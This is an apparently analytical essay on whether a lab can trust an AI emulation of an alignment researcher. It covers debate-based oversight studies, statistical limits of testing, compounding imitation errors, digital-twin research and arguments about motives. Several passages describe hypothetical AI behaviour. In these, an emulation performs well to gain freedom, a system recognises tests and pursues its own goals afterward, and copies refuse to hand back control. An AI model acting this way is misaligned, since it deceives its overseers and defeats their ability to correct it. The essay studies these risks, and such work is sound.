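Early experiments with debate had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short arguments for each side did not help people answer hard reading questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters and longer debates. Judges who couldn't see the text under discussion were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters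 and found that human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

In both of those experiments, the debaters had read a passage that the judge hadn't, so they could settle a dispute by quoting it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also tested tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. On those tasks, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. An original reading an emulation's answer to an open problem is usually in the same position as that judge, because they can read the whole memo but can't tell whether it is right.

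*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debates helped people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately than a single adviser did. The gain was up to about 15 percentage points for people with mainstream beliefs, but at most about five points for people who started out sceptical of the mainstream view. If the same pattern holds when an original judges an emulation's work, debate would help least where the original's starting beliefs are wrong.

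*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) studied how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. Engels and colleagues rated models as overseers and opponents in four games, using the Elo scale from chess. They estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger, a gap at which the weaker player in chess has an expected score of about 9%. Even with the best arrangement of intermediate overseers, the estimate was 52% for debate and 14% or less for the other three games, one of which was finding a backdoor hidden in code. These estimates extrapolate from simple games, so the ranking of the games is more useful than the percentages.

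A dishonest debater can also break a false claim into so many steps that neither side can find the bad one, even if both know there must be one. Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, is meant to prevent this, but its mathematical guarantee holds only if the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its steps. A long conceptual argument about a future AI system might not meet that condition.

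All of the experiments with judges used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, because otherwise they couldn't have scored the judges. The experiments can show whether a procedure helps people who know less than someone else, but applying the results to questions whose answers nobody knows is an extrapolation. A lab would still be foolish to ignore them. It would almost certainly learn more by asking the original to judge a debate about a memo than by asking whether they might have written it.

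### Expert intuition and alignment research

Where no external check exists, the lab relies on the original's intuition about the subject. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied experienced firefighters, set out to explore their disagreement about expert intuition and found that they largely agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives their two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues.

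Firefighters and chess players can meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters mostly don't, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide, because people feel sure of intuitions they have no basis for. They add that a professional can have skill at some tasks and none at others.

Alignment researchers learn within hours whether their code works, and within weeks or months whether an experiment holds up or a colleague can break a monitor. This feedback ought to give them good instincts about monitors for present-day models. But they have had no feedback on whether a method will control a system far more capable than any that exists, and the cues they learned on weaker models may stop working. If a memo on controlling such a system feels right to the original, that may be only because it is familiar.

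The test could even make this worse if the lab used it for practice. A researcher who saw their score after each memo would get fast, clear feedback and would probably become much better at recognising their own work. This would improve their judgment of fidelity, and might well make them more confident, without improving their judgment of correctness.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a related difficulty in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020). A car owner who knows nothing about engines can tell a good mechanic by whether the car starts. Nguyen calls a subject a cognitive island if non-experts have no such test and the subject isn't connected to another that has one. Only experts can recognise expertise there. Nguyen doesn't think this makes it impossible to find good experts on an island, but he warns that people with slightly bad judgment will choose advisers who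 share it, and that the advice will then make their judgment worse.

Alignment research is only partly an island, since some of it connects to mathematics and to experiments that outsiders can repeat. A researcher who keeps producing valid proofs and working attacks has shown an ability that anyone can see. But they may still be bad at choosing research directions or defining concepts, and those parts of the field are much closer to Nguyen's description.

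An emulation makes the trap easier to fall into. Someone looking for an adviser at least chooses among people who formed their views separately. The lab builds the emulation from the original, then asks the original to approve it. If the original judges research directions poorly, a few rounds of the emulation proposing and the original approving could leave both far from anything an independent expert would accept.

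### A pass does not fix the emulation's ability

An emulation that passes need not be about as able as the original. Christiano's essay gives an example in which matching someone's behavior differs from matching their skill. A person teaching a robot to stack blocks succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over exactly as the person does, so it will match the person most often by failing every time. The person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does.

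Arbital's version of the argument adds that constant failure also makes the robot hardest to tell from the person. Measured by distinguishing advantage, however, a robot that always failed would only tie with one that stacked the blocks slowly on 95% of its attempts. The best possible judge would be right 97.5% of the time about either. A robot that never failed would be the easiest to tell from the person. Developers who went by the judge's score would therefore have no reason to prefer the robot that usually succeeded to the one that always failed, and some reason to avoid the one that never failed.

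Memos on very hard questions could work the same way. A researcher might solve 30% of such questions and, for the rest, write a careful account of why the question remains open. An emulation that solves none of them but writes such accounts perfectly differs from the researcher on 30% of the questions. The best possible judge would be right 65% of the time, and over 40 memos the emulation would pass more often than not.

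An emulation that solved 60% of the questions in the researcher's own style would be equally hard to catch, because its score also differs from the researcher's by 30 percentage points. An emulation could therefore pass whether it can solve none of these problems or twice as many as the researcher.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that a good imitator may need more ability than the person it imitates. He thinks it is harder to copy a Go master's play so closely that a scholar couldn't tell the difference than to beat the master. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives the example of a list in which each entry is the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that predicts the text from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. Research papers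 pose a somewhat similar problem, since the abstract states the result at the start, though the researcher may have written it last, after months of experiments.

Passing the 40-memo test is easier than predicting the exact words of a particular memo, because the emulation only has to write memos like the researcher's. It could pick its own primes and multiply them, as the person did. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies more to training than to the test. Training a model to predict a researcher's record very accurately may give it abilities that the researcher lacks and that it has no occasion to use in the test.

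A lab could test the emulation for abilities the researcher lacks. It would choose problems that the researcher failed to solve but whose answers can be checked, and ask the emulation to solve them by any means, without imitating anyone. If the emulation solved many, the lab would know it was more capable than a copy of the researcher. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because a system trained to match the researcher might keep doing so even when asked to do better.

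## From tested items to untested high-stakes ones

An emulation that passes the test will work almost entirely on questions that were not in it. Most will be routine, but a few will be high-stakes, meaning that a wrong answer would do serious damage or be impossible to undo. The lab most wants a guarantee for these high-stakes questions, but the test gives only a weak one, even in the case that is easiest to analyze, where new questions come from the same pool as the tested ones.

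### Three hundred answers without a divergence

The 40-memo test yields only guesses about authorship, but a lab can also count differences directly. It asks the researcher and the emulation the same 300 questions separately and compares their recommendations. A divergence is a case where following the emulation instead of the researcher would change what the lab does.

Suppose the lab finds no divergences. If p is the chance that the emulation diverges on a question picked at random, the chance of seeing none in n questions is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean result would happen only one time in 20:

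(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an emulation matches the researcher on all 300 test questions, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its divergence rate at about 1%, so a perfect result is compatible with ten divergences in the next 1,000 answers. A single divergence among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Real results would probably be worse, because researchers don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice.

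The 1% limit applies to the pool as a whole. If high-stakes questions make up 0.1% of the pool, an emulation could diverge on every one of them and still be well within the limit. A random sample of 300 questions would contain no high-stakes ones 74% of the time (0.999^300), and the lab would then learn nothing about them.

| Random questions tested, with no divergence | Limit on divergences across the pool | Chance that the test included no high-stakes question |
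|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7% | 96% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Even 3,000 questions would include only about three high-stakes ones, and three matching answers are compatible with a divergence rate of up to 63% on such questions. To lower that limit to 1%, the lab would need 300 high-stakes questions, which means sampling about 300,000 questions at random.

### Losses that come from rare questions

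Average fidelity is a poor guide to expected harm when most of the harm comes from a few questions. Suppose one question in 1,000 is high-stakes, and a divergence loses the lab 10,000 days of work on a high-stakes question but one day on a routine one. An emulation that diverges on 1% of routine questions and never on high-stakes ones will lose the lab about ten days per 1,000 questions. One that is perfect on routine questions but diverges on one high-stakes question in ten will lose it 1,000 days on average. A lab choosing by average match would pick the second emulation, which matches the researcher on 99.99% of questions rather than 99%, and lose a hundred times as much work.

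The lab can largely fix this by choosing test questions according to their stakes. Let w be the cost of a divergence on a given question, and W the total of these costs over the whole pool. If the lab picks each question with probability w/W, the chance that a picked question shows a divergence is

Σ (w/W) × p = expected loss / W

where p is now the chance of a divergence on that particular question. The rule of three therefore limits the expected loss itself, as a share of everything at risk. In this example a sample of 300 would contain about 273 high-stakes questions and 27 routine ones. If the lab found no divergence, it could be 95% confident that the expected loss was at most about 110 days per 1,000 questions. The same clean result from a purely random sample would allow a loss of about 10,000 days.

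A researcher who answers 200 questions a year will meet a high-stakes one about once in five years, so nobody has 273 real examples. The lab would have to make up most of the examples, and people may answer differently when nothing depends on the answer. The emulation might also act differently if it could tell that a question was part of a test.

The lab also has to know which questions are high-stakes, and some look routine at the time. A memo on how long to keep log files might seem trivial until the lab discovers that the deleted logs held the only evidence that an AI system had misbehaved. Keeping some randomly chosen questions in the test gives the lab a small chance of catching such cases.

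### How engineers approach very rare failures

The same arithmetic applies to flight-control software, where the requirements are much stricter. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this standard would average about ten billion hours between failures, so engineers testing a single copy could expect to wait more than a million years to see one. With 10,000 copies running at once, they could still expect to wait 114 years.

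Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli studied a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as its programmers removed six bugs. They calculated that, if the trend continued, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years. Running several separately written versions wouldn't help either, because no feasible experiment could show that the versions fail independently at such low rates. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion about what engineers can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but warns that it is very difficult to show extremely high reliability this way.

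Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly, because engineers can cover years of use in a short time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard would take only 16 days. An emulated researcher seems at first to fit this exception, since it might face only a few important questions a month and a lab could run thousands of copies on practice questions overnight.

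But Butler and Finelli point out that the tester also has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than producing it. This is true of research memos. To be confident that fewer than one memo in a million makes a disastrous recommendation, a lab would need to check three million memos and find none that do. Reading them at half an hour each would take one person about 750 years.

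Aviation standards are relevant if the lab plans to let the emulation act alone where one mistake would be a disaster, even though few labs would demand them of a researcher and nobody has shown that the original researcher meets them. Testing can rule out frequent failures, but confidence about very rare ones has to come from other sources, such as knowledge of how the emulation works or an outside check on each high-stakes decision.

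### Conditions the lab did not test

So far the new questions have come from the same pool as the old ones. In practice the lab will probably use the emulation in conditions quite unlike the test. This difference is called a distribution shift, and the rule of three gives no limit for what happens after one.

The emulation might choose its own questions and work alone for a month, but the original researcher built their record over years of working among colleagues. If a colleague talked the researcher out of a bad experiment, the record might contain only the good experiment that replaced it. An emulation working alone would not get such advice, and the lab would not learn from finished memos how much the researcher had depended on it.

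Running many copies makes rare questions come up more often. If 100 copies each answer 1,000 questions in a year, together they will meet about 100 high-stakes ones, while the original met one every five years. The 1% limit from the earlier test would allow up to about 1,000 divergences in that year. The copies might also read one another's memos, so much of what they respond to would come from emulations rather than from people, as it did for the researcher.

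The lab might also let the emulation delete data or release a model without waiting for approval. A mistaken release may be impossible to undo, whereas a wrong memo does no harm if a colleague reads it and objects.

Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, argues in his research agenda that distribution shift is inevitable in general settings. He suggests that AI systems should detect unfamiliar situations and then act cautiously, for instance by asking for help. An emulation could ask the original researcher whenever a question looked unlike the tested ones. This is sensible, but if each of 100 copies asked one question a day and each answer took half an hour, the researcher would need 50 hours a day to answer them. The lab would also need to test separately whether the emulation could recognize unfamiliar situations.

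### How small divergences add up

A month of research involves many small decisions, such as which experiment to run next, when a result is good enough and whether to ask someone. At 100 a day for 20 working days, that comes to 2,000 decisions. If the emulation diverges from the researcher on 0.1% of them, its chance of getting through the month without diverging is 0.999^2000, or 13.5%. For a 95% chance, the divergence rate would have to be about one in 39,000. By the rule of three, a lab would need about 117,000 consecutive matching decisions to establish that.

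Many divergences won't matter. If the emulation runs two experiments in the opposite order, it will probably reach the same conclusion. The serious divergences are the ones that lead to others. Researchers have studied these in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's recorded actions.

The difficulty is that the system's own actions affect which situations it meets next (Ross and Bagnell, 2010, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*). A driver who always stays in lane leaves no record of how to get back into it. If a system that learns from that driver drifts slightly, it reaches a position the record doesn't cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell show that the resulting upper bound on total loss grows with the square of the run's length.

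A simple version of the argument shows where the square comes from. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, as long as the system is still in situations the expert would have reached, and let T be the number of steps. In the worst case the system never recovers, so a mistake at the start spoils all T steps, a mistake at the next step spoils T − 1, and so on. Adding these up gives an expected loss of

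ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε at 0.1%, the formula gives about 0.2 spoiled steps in a run of 20 and about 20 in a run of 200, roughly a hundredfold increase for ten times the length. It overestimates the number for very long runs because a step can't be spoiled twice. After correcting for this, a run of 2,000 steps would have about 1,140 spoiled steps on average, compared with two if the system recovered at once from every mistake.

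With the same error rate per decision, the emulation's month of working alone could therefore be almost entirely fine or mostly wasted. A test on separate one-page memos can't distinguish these cases, since each memo starts fresh from a situation someone at the lab set up.

Later work has weakened the pessimistic result. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) confirm that, in the worst case, the standard method's loss unavoidably grows with the square of the run's length, but they show that a different training objective can do better. The system must learn by maximizing the probability it assigns to what the expert did, and use the same rule of behavior at every step. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the loss then grows only in proportion to the length of the run. If the total at stake in a run is fixed, the loss doesn't grow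 with length at all. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with this, and their results for language generation mostly did.

These conditions are hard to meet when the expert is a researcher. The theory assumes that some setting of the model matches the expert exactly, and that the training data consists of complete runs as long as the ones the system will later perform. A 20-year career contains only 240 months, and the researcher probably recorded few of them decision by decision. People also don't always do the same thing in the same situation, and for such experts Foster and colleagues prove that growth with the square can be unavoidable when every step has something at stake, unless a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes holds.

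Recovery is also central to an older remedy they describe, in which the system acts during training and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. A lab could do this by pausing the emulation partway through a run and asking the original researcher what they would do next. The total loss then grows in proportion to the length of the run multiplied by the most loss that any one wrong step can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A badly chosen experiment causes little loss because the researcher can drop it the next day, but taking over immediately after an irreversible release does not reduce the loss at all.

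Language models that imitate people provide some evidence of the effect. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,001 characters, BehaviorChain, in which models repeatedly predicted a character's next action and did worse as the chain of actions got longer. In *TwinVoice*'s own tests on imitating individuals, models were relatively good at matching opinions and vocabulary, but recalling facts from the person's history was among their weakest points. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may be better. Still, an emulation that sounded right but forgot why it had rejected an approach in the first week would do much better on short memos than on a month's work.

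### Digital twins of ordinary people

The largest studies of how well language models copy particular people concern "digital twins", which answer survey questions and take part in experiments in someone's place. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) at Columbia Business School built each twin by giving GPT-4.1 one person's answers to 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and preferences. They ran 19 new preregistered studies with both the people and their twins, and compared the answers on 164 outcomes. The topics ranged from sharing news articles to accepting an algorithm's hiring decisions.

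The twins' accuracy was about 75%. Peng and colleagues measured this by how far a twin's answer was from the person's, as a share of the scale, so an answer two points off on a scale from 0 to 8 counts as 75% accurate. In earlier data on the same group, people who answered questions a second time matched their first answers with 82% accuracy. Answers picked at random would have scored 63%, so 75% is not as close to 82% as it looks. Twins that knew only 14 demographic facts, such as age, education and religion, did about as well as those with all 500 answers.

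Peng and colleagues also measured how well the twins captured differences between people. For each outcome, they checked whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. The average correlation was about 0.2, where 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relation. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

An emulation can easily score well on accuracy while failing to copy the individual. Suppose 100 researchers rate their worry about a monitor from 0 to 100, and all of them answer between 60 and 80. A program that always answers 70 is never more than ten points off, so it scores at least 90% for every researcher without using any information about them. For one of the Columbia outcomes, adding the full set of personal answers raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, a large improvement in telling people apart, but raised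 accuracy only from 89% to 91%.

The twins' correlation of 0.2 is better than it sounds. Peng and colleagues trained a standard statistical model on other participants' actual answers to each question, which the twins never saw. The model needed data from about 180 participants to match the twins, and with 650 its correlation was still below 0.29. The correlations are low partly because questionnaire answers are little help in predicting how a person will react to a new question.

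Park et al. (2024), an earlier study that built twins of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts, had seemed much more encouraging. As Peng and colleagues report it, the twins matched people's answers to a well-known social survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook it. The two results don't contradict each other. By the same type of ratio, the Columbia twins would score about 92% and random answers about 77%, although the retest used different questions. Park et al. found a higher correlation, but they calculated it across the questions each person answered. If nearly everyone worries more about burglary than about jaywalking, a twin that reflects this will rank the two correctly for each person without capturing anything particular to them. The social survey may also have been in the language model's training data.

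A lab testing an emulated researcher could make the same mistake. Suppose that any competent alignment researcher would give the same answer to 270 of the 300 test questions. Matching the original on those shows only that the emulation is competent. The other 30 test whether it shares the original's own judgment, and by the rule of three, finding no mismatches on 30 questions puts an upper limit of about 10% on the mismatch rate. To find out which questions those are, the lab could give all 300 to a capable model that has no information about the researcher. If that model also matched nearly every answer, the test was too easy to show whether the emulation had copied anyone in particular.

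### Where the twins went wrong

The published version of the Columbia study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, it covers 1,784 participants and finds the full twins only slightly more accurate than a generic persona. It lists five distortions. The twins underused personal details, answered as stereotypes, and were more accurate for people with high incomes and education. They were also too optimistic about people and technology, and more rational than the people they copied.

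The optimism is a particular concern for alignment work. In the 2025 version, the twins tended to treat technology as a safe tool under human control more than the people did. An emulation of a sceptical researcher that leaned the same way would approve too many schemes. Peng and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a twin's answers are pulled towards those of the underlying language model. This would explain several of the distortions. If they are right, the pull should be strongest where the person's record is least informative. High-stakes questions are rare in the record, so the lab might get answers to them that are much closer to the generic model's than to the researcher's.

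Too little variation in an emulation's responses also matters more in extreme cases. The lab may value a researcher because once every few years they say that everyone should stop immediately. An emulation that said "proceed with caution" on those occasions would still match the researcher on almost every other day.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found much the same with several newer models. Average accuracy on 17 decision tasks was 68% to 72%, but most of the correlations for individual questions were below 0.3. The twins underestimated high answers and overestimated low ones. In a vaccine scenario where people often prefer the risk of doing nothing to the risk of acting, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, while twins based on five of the models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. People's reluctance may well be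 a mistake here, but a lab might be relying on similar reluctance when it lets an emulation decide whether to release something.

Zhang and Ma also used data collected at different points in the COVID-19 pandemic. Giving the twins the date and an account of what was happening did not consistently improve their predictions, although the models usually recognised the information. Outside observers also find humans easier to predict than twins. Peng and colleagues asked a group of mostly scholars and managers to estimate the results of five experiments, separately for people and for twins. All five human results fell within the 95% confidence interval of the estimates, but three of the twins' results fell outside it. The original's colleagues may likewise be good at predicting what the original would do in a crisis but poor at predicting what the emulation would do.

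None of these twins was a researcher. They worked from questionnaires, and a developer with a researcher's papers, code and notebooks would have far more relevant material. Zhang and Ma found that relevance matters, since personality-related answers alone predicted other personality answers almost as well as a much fuller profile did. If the record contains little about decisions made under pressure, an emulated researcher might therefore copy technical judgments well but those decisions poorly.

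### Copying the mechanism

There is a good argument that a lab can learn how an emulation will answer extraordinary questions by testing it on ordinary ones. If the emulation gives the researcher's answers because it reasons as the researcher does, the same reasoning should produce the researcher's answers to new questions. Nobody checks a pocket calculator on every possible sum, because people know how it adds. A strict brain emulation is meant to carry over to new situations for the same reason. Labs treat people similarly, letting an experienced researcher handle a first emergency without having tested them on 300 emergencies.

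With a person, though, the lab can draw on what it knows about people in general, including how other researchers have handled emergencies. An emulation trained on text may lack the usual human connections between habits. Zhang and Ma warn that people and language models can give similar answers based on different internal representations. In their comparison, the networks of words that people and models associate with psychological terms shared fewer than half their words.

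The case for extension therefore depends on whether the emulation copies the researcher's reasoning, and finding no divergence on familiar questions is weak evidence that it does. If an imitation captured only surface patterns but matched the researcher on 99.9% of familiar questions, it would have a 74% chance of matching on all 300 in a test, only a little lower than the chance for a true copy of the reasoning.

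Unfamiliar questions can separate a surface imitation from a true copy. If the imitation matches the researcher on only half of these questions, it will match on ten in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, whereas a true copy should do so nearly every time. Ten well-chosen unfamiliar questions could therefore be better evidence than 300 familiar ones. They would have to differ from anything in the researcher's record, and an answer that any competent person could give should not be enough to match the researcher's. The lab should also vary what makes the questions unfamiliar, because an emulation could copy how the researcher analyses a new kind of monitor without copying how they decide when to stop and call someone.

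If an emulation's answers to unfamiliar questions matched the researcher's, the lab would have reason to expect fidelity beyond the test. Direct evidence about the mechanism from inside the emulation could strengthen that expectation. It should still weaken as conditions get further from those the lab has tried, because even a good copy of a mechanism will have small errors, which can add up over a long run.

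### How people behave in extreme conditions

A perfect copy would not diverge from the original, but it might still be unsafe, because the original might behave badly in the same conditions. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, shares this concern about extreme or unusual circumstances in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description of people as safe only in the sense that they have passed "certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

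The original earned their good record in ordinary human circumstances. They work at normal speed, sleep every night, answer to a manager and can do only limited damage in an afternoon. An emulation might think ten times as fast, know that a hundred copies of it exist, spend what feels like years without talking to anyone else, and control systems that no single employee has ever controlled. These conditions could overwhelm a scanned brain. A model trained on text may experience nothing, but its inputs would still be unlike anything in the record.

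Gaining power is perhaps the most worrying of these changes. The same wiki page quotes a pessimistic suggestion that people are friendly largely because it helps them cooperate with others of similar power, and that this friendliness often breaks down when someone gains more. If that is true of the original, even the original may not know it. They could sincerely predict that they would hand control back when asked, and both they and a perfectly faithful emulation could then refuse.

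It is hard to say how likely this is. Many people have held great power without abusing it, and human reasoning has coped with environments very different from those it evolved in. *Just Imitate Humans?* also argues that small errors in copying someone's values are unlikely to be disastrous, because only an extreme error would make a normal person completely indifferent to human life. It adds that operators could keep control by giving the imitations good reasons to cooperate, since rebelling would go against the imitations' own interests if everyone was reasonably content. That argument is plausible for a few imitations doing ordinary work, but less convincing for a large group that works much faster than its operators and has come to depend on them less.

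A lab could respond by keeping the emulation's conditions as ordinary as possible. It could limit runs to a few days, have the emulation work with human colleagues, and require someone's approval for anything irreversible. These conditions would be closer to ones in which both the original and the emulation have a record. But the lab would give up much of the speed and scale that made the emulation attractive.

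## From matching outputs to trustworthy motives

A lab that limits an emulation to short, supervised runs will sooner or later want to relax those limits. How the emulation behaves after that depends partly on its motives, meaning whatever in its workings steers it towards one action rather than another. Suppose the researcher writes a memo reporting a flaw in a monitor because they don't want an AI system to get past it. The emulation might write the same memo for the same reason, or because a series of good memos will earn it more freedom, and nobody could tell which from the memo alone.

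### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behavior alone cannot settle whether a system is intelligent, even if we include how it would have responded to other questions. He imagines a machine for typed conversations of a fixed length, such as an hour. Its builders have somehow listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with that sentence and types the next line. When the judge answers, it finds one that starts with all three lines, and so on. The machine would pass any hour-long test, although it only searches a list.

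Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^4000 possible strings of 1,000 words. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so the list would not fit in it even if hardly any of the strings were sensible. This doesn't hurt Block's argument, because he is asking what intelligence is and needs only a machine that could exist in principle. But it matters to a lab, because a real system with limited memory that gives good answers to a wide range of new questions must be working something out.

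Another objection is that the intelligence in the machine's replies belongs to whoever wrote the list, not to the machine. The same objection would apply to an emulation that mostly repeated the researcher's old arguments.

Block also discusses an older argument that is more useful for thinking about motives. Philosophers have imagined perfect actors who show every sign of pain but feel none. The same behavior could come from pain and ordinary wishes, or from no pain and an overwhelming wish to seem in pain. Block says the argument doesn't seem to work for intelligence, because anything that could pretend that well would apparently have to be intelligent, so he needs the lookup machine to get around this problem.

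A pass is therefore better evidence of ability than of motives. An emulation that keeps finding the flaws the researcher would find must have some of the researcher's skill, but it need not share the researcher's concern for safety. An employee who cares only about promotion can write excellent safety memos as long as managers reward them.

The opposite mistake is to distrust a system just because it works differently inside. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and publish in our journals, but whose minds work on quite different principles from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that they aren't intelligent. An emulation could likewise reach its conclusions in an unfamiliar way and still have the right goals.

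### The program that passed for a paranoid patient

PARRY, a program written at Stanford in the early 1970s, passed a test with expert judges using very simple methods. It played a paranoid patient in a typed psychiatric interview. It searched each sentence from the interviewer for patterns classed as hostile, friendly or neutral. Hostile patterns raised the values of variables labelled fear, anger and mistrust, and other patterns let them fall. The program then chose a reply from prewritten lists, according to the topic and the current values. If anger was high, for example, it might pick a line from the list of hostile counter-attacks.

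In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...*, Colby and Hilf (1972) had eight psychiatrists each interview a patient and the program, without telling them that one was a program. They sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the patient. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Colby and Hilf then asked 100 computer scientists the same question, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right.

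When Colby, Hilf and a colleague (1971) introduced PARRY, they said its success would depend on tests like this. In their view, a simulation succeeds when its behavior in some context is indistinguishable from the real thing, and a description of its mechanism then provides a theoretical explanation of the process it simulates. The result therefore counted as support for PARRY as a model of how paranoia operates, though not of how it develops.

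Matching outputs are weak evidence of matching reasons. A program with no variable for mistrust could have picked replies from the same lists. The choice of patient also made the program's errors harder to notice. People expect someone with paranoia to be guarded and to change the subject, so they can easily mistake a reply that misses the point for a symptom. In one published transcript, the doctor asks how the patient likes the hospital, and the program replies that it doesn't communicate very much with others. That reply could reflect suspicion or a failure to process the question.

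The psychiatrists may also have had a moderate ability to tell the two apart. They gave 21 correct answers out of 41, so their true success rate could be as high as 66%, and all the judges worked from the same eight pairs of interviews. Colby and Hilf wrote that the ideal judges would know both psychiatry and computer science and would conduct the interviews themselves, and that PARRY would not pass such a test.

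### An argument that matching outputs is enough

A forum post called *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* argues that the inside of a system doesn't matter if its outputs match a person's closely enough. It starts from a very demanding version of the Turing test, assuming that for any person there could be a machine whose outputs no detector can statistically distinguish from that person's. The detector can be any combination of people and computers using up to 10^30 computing operations. The comparison covers about a year of life, with many copies of the person and the machine starting in various everyday states, such as sleepy, distracted or slightly drunk.

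In the post's next thought experiment, machines replace the people they emulate one at a time, starting with someone powerful like the US president. If the first replacement made the world turn out detectably different, the rest of the world would have acted as a detector, and the machine would have failed the test. So if the machine passes, the outcome must be the same. The same reasoning applies to every later replacement, until machines fill every position of influence. The world then has exactly the prospects it would have had under human government, which is one of the post's definitions of aligned AI. A second version starts with the best possible team of up to ten billion humans and replaces them in the same way.

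The replacement argument works if the machines match exactly, but if they match only approximately, small differences can add up, as they can over repeated updates to one emulation. If each replacement changes the probability of some disaster by at most one in a billion, then after eight billion replacements the argument puts no limit on the total change.

A commenter raised a similar worry by comparing the machines to grains of sand, which pile up harmlessly until they avalanche. The post's proposer answered that a pile of exact copies would behave like any other pile from the same batch. That is right, but a lab's copies will only be approximate.

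Most of the disagreement under the post was about testing. One commenter argued that a sufficiently capable AI system could work out that it was being tested, do what the testers wanted, and pursue its own goals later. The proposer replied that such a system would have failed the test, because the person it was copying would have acted differently. The commenter objected that a test comes before the behavior that matters. Suppose an applicant passes a bank's test for trustworthiness, gets the job and steals everything within reach. It would be odd to say this person had failed the test. If the bank had also advertised on a private forum for brilliant con artists, passing would mean almost nothing, because the con artists would know how to seem honest.

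The proposer's final answer was that the strong test is a mathematical criterion, like a building's center of mass. A machine either meets it or doesn't, and nobody performs the test.

The proposer and the commenter use the word "test" differently. The proposer means a property that covers all circumstances, including those nobody will observe until it is too late. A machine with that property is as safe as the person it copies, because it would betray the lab only in the cases where the person would, and with the same probability. Its motives would make no further difference. The commenter means a finite test, like the one with 40 memos, which covers only a few circumstances. The lab has to predict how the machine will behave in all the others, and it can't do that well without knowing something about the machine's motives.

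So the argument holds for an emulation that has the property, but it doesn't help a lab that has only run the test. The proposer suggested bridging that gap by arguing that machine learning tends to find the simplest model that fits the data, and that the simplest model of a person would not include unusual additions such as a plan to turn against the lab later. If that is true, a good fit to the person's record would also be good evidence about the untested cases.

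### Would an imitator turn against people?

The most careful defense of that idea is Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025). They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. If a system trained to imitate humans took control and let everyone die, it would be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell from a person. Since training pushes the system to imitate humans well, they think anyone who predicts such an outcome should be able to justify every step leading to it.

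They then rebut six arguments for the opposite view, restating each in their own words. One comes from David Krueger, who suggested in 2019 that "achieve this goal" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal the way a human would". A learner shown cases where the two look the same might pick up the simpler one. That would be dangerous because the surest way to achieve almost any goal is to take control of everything that might interfere.

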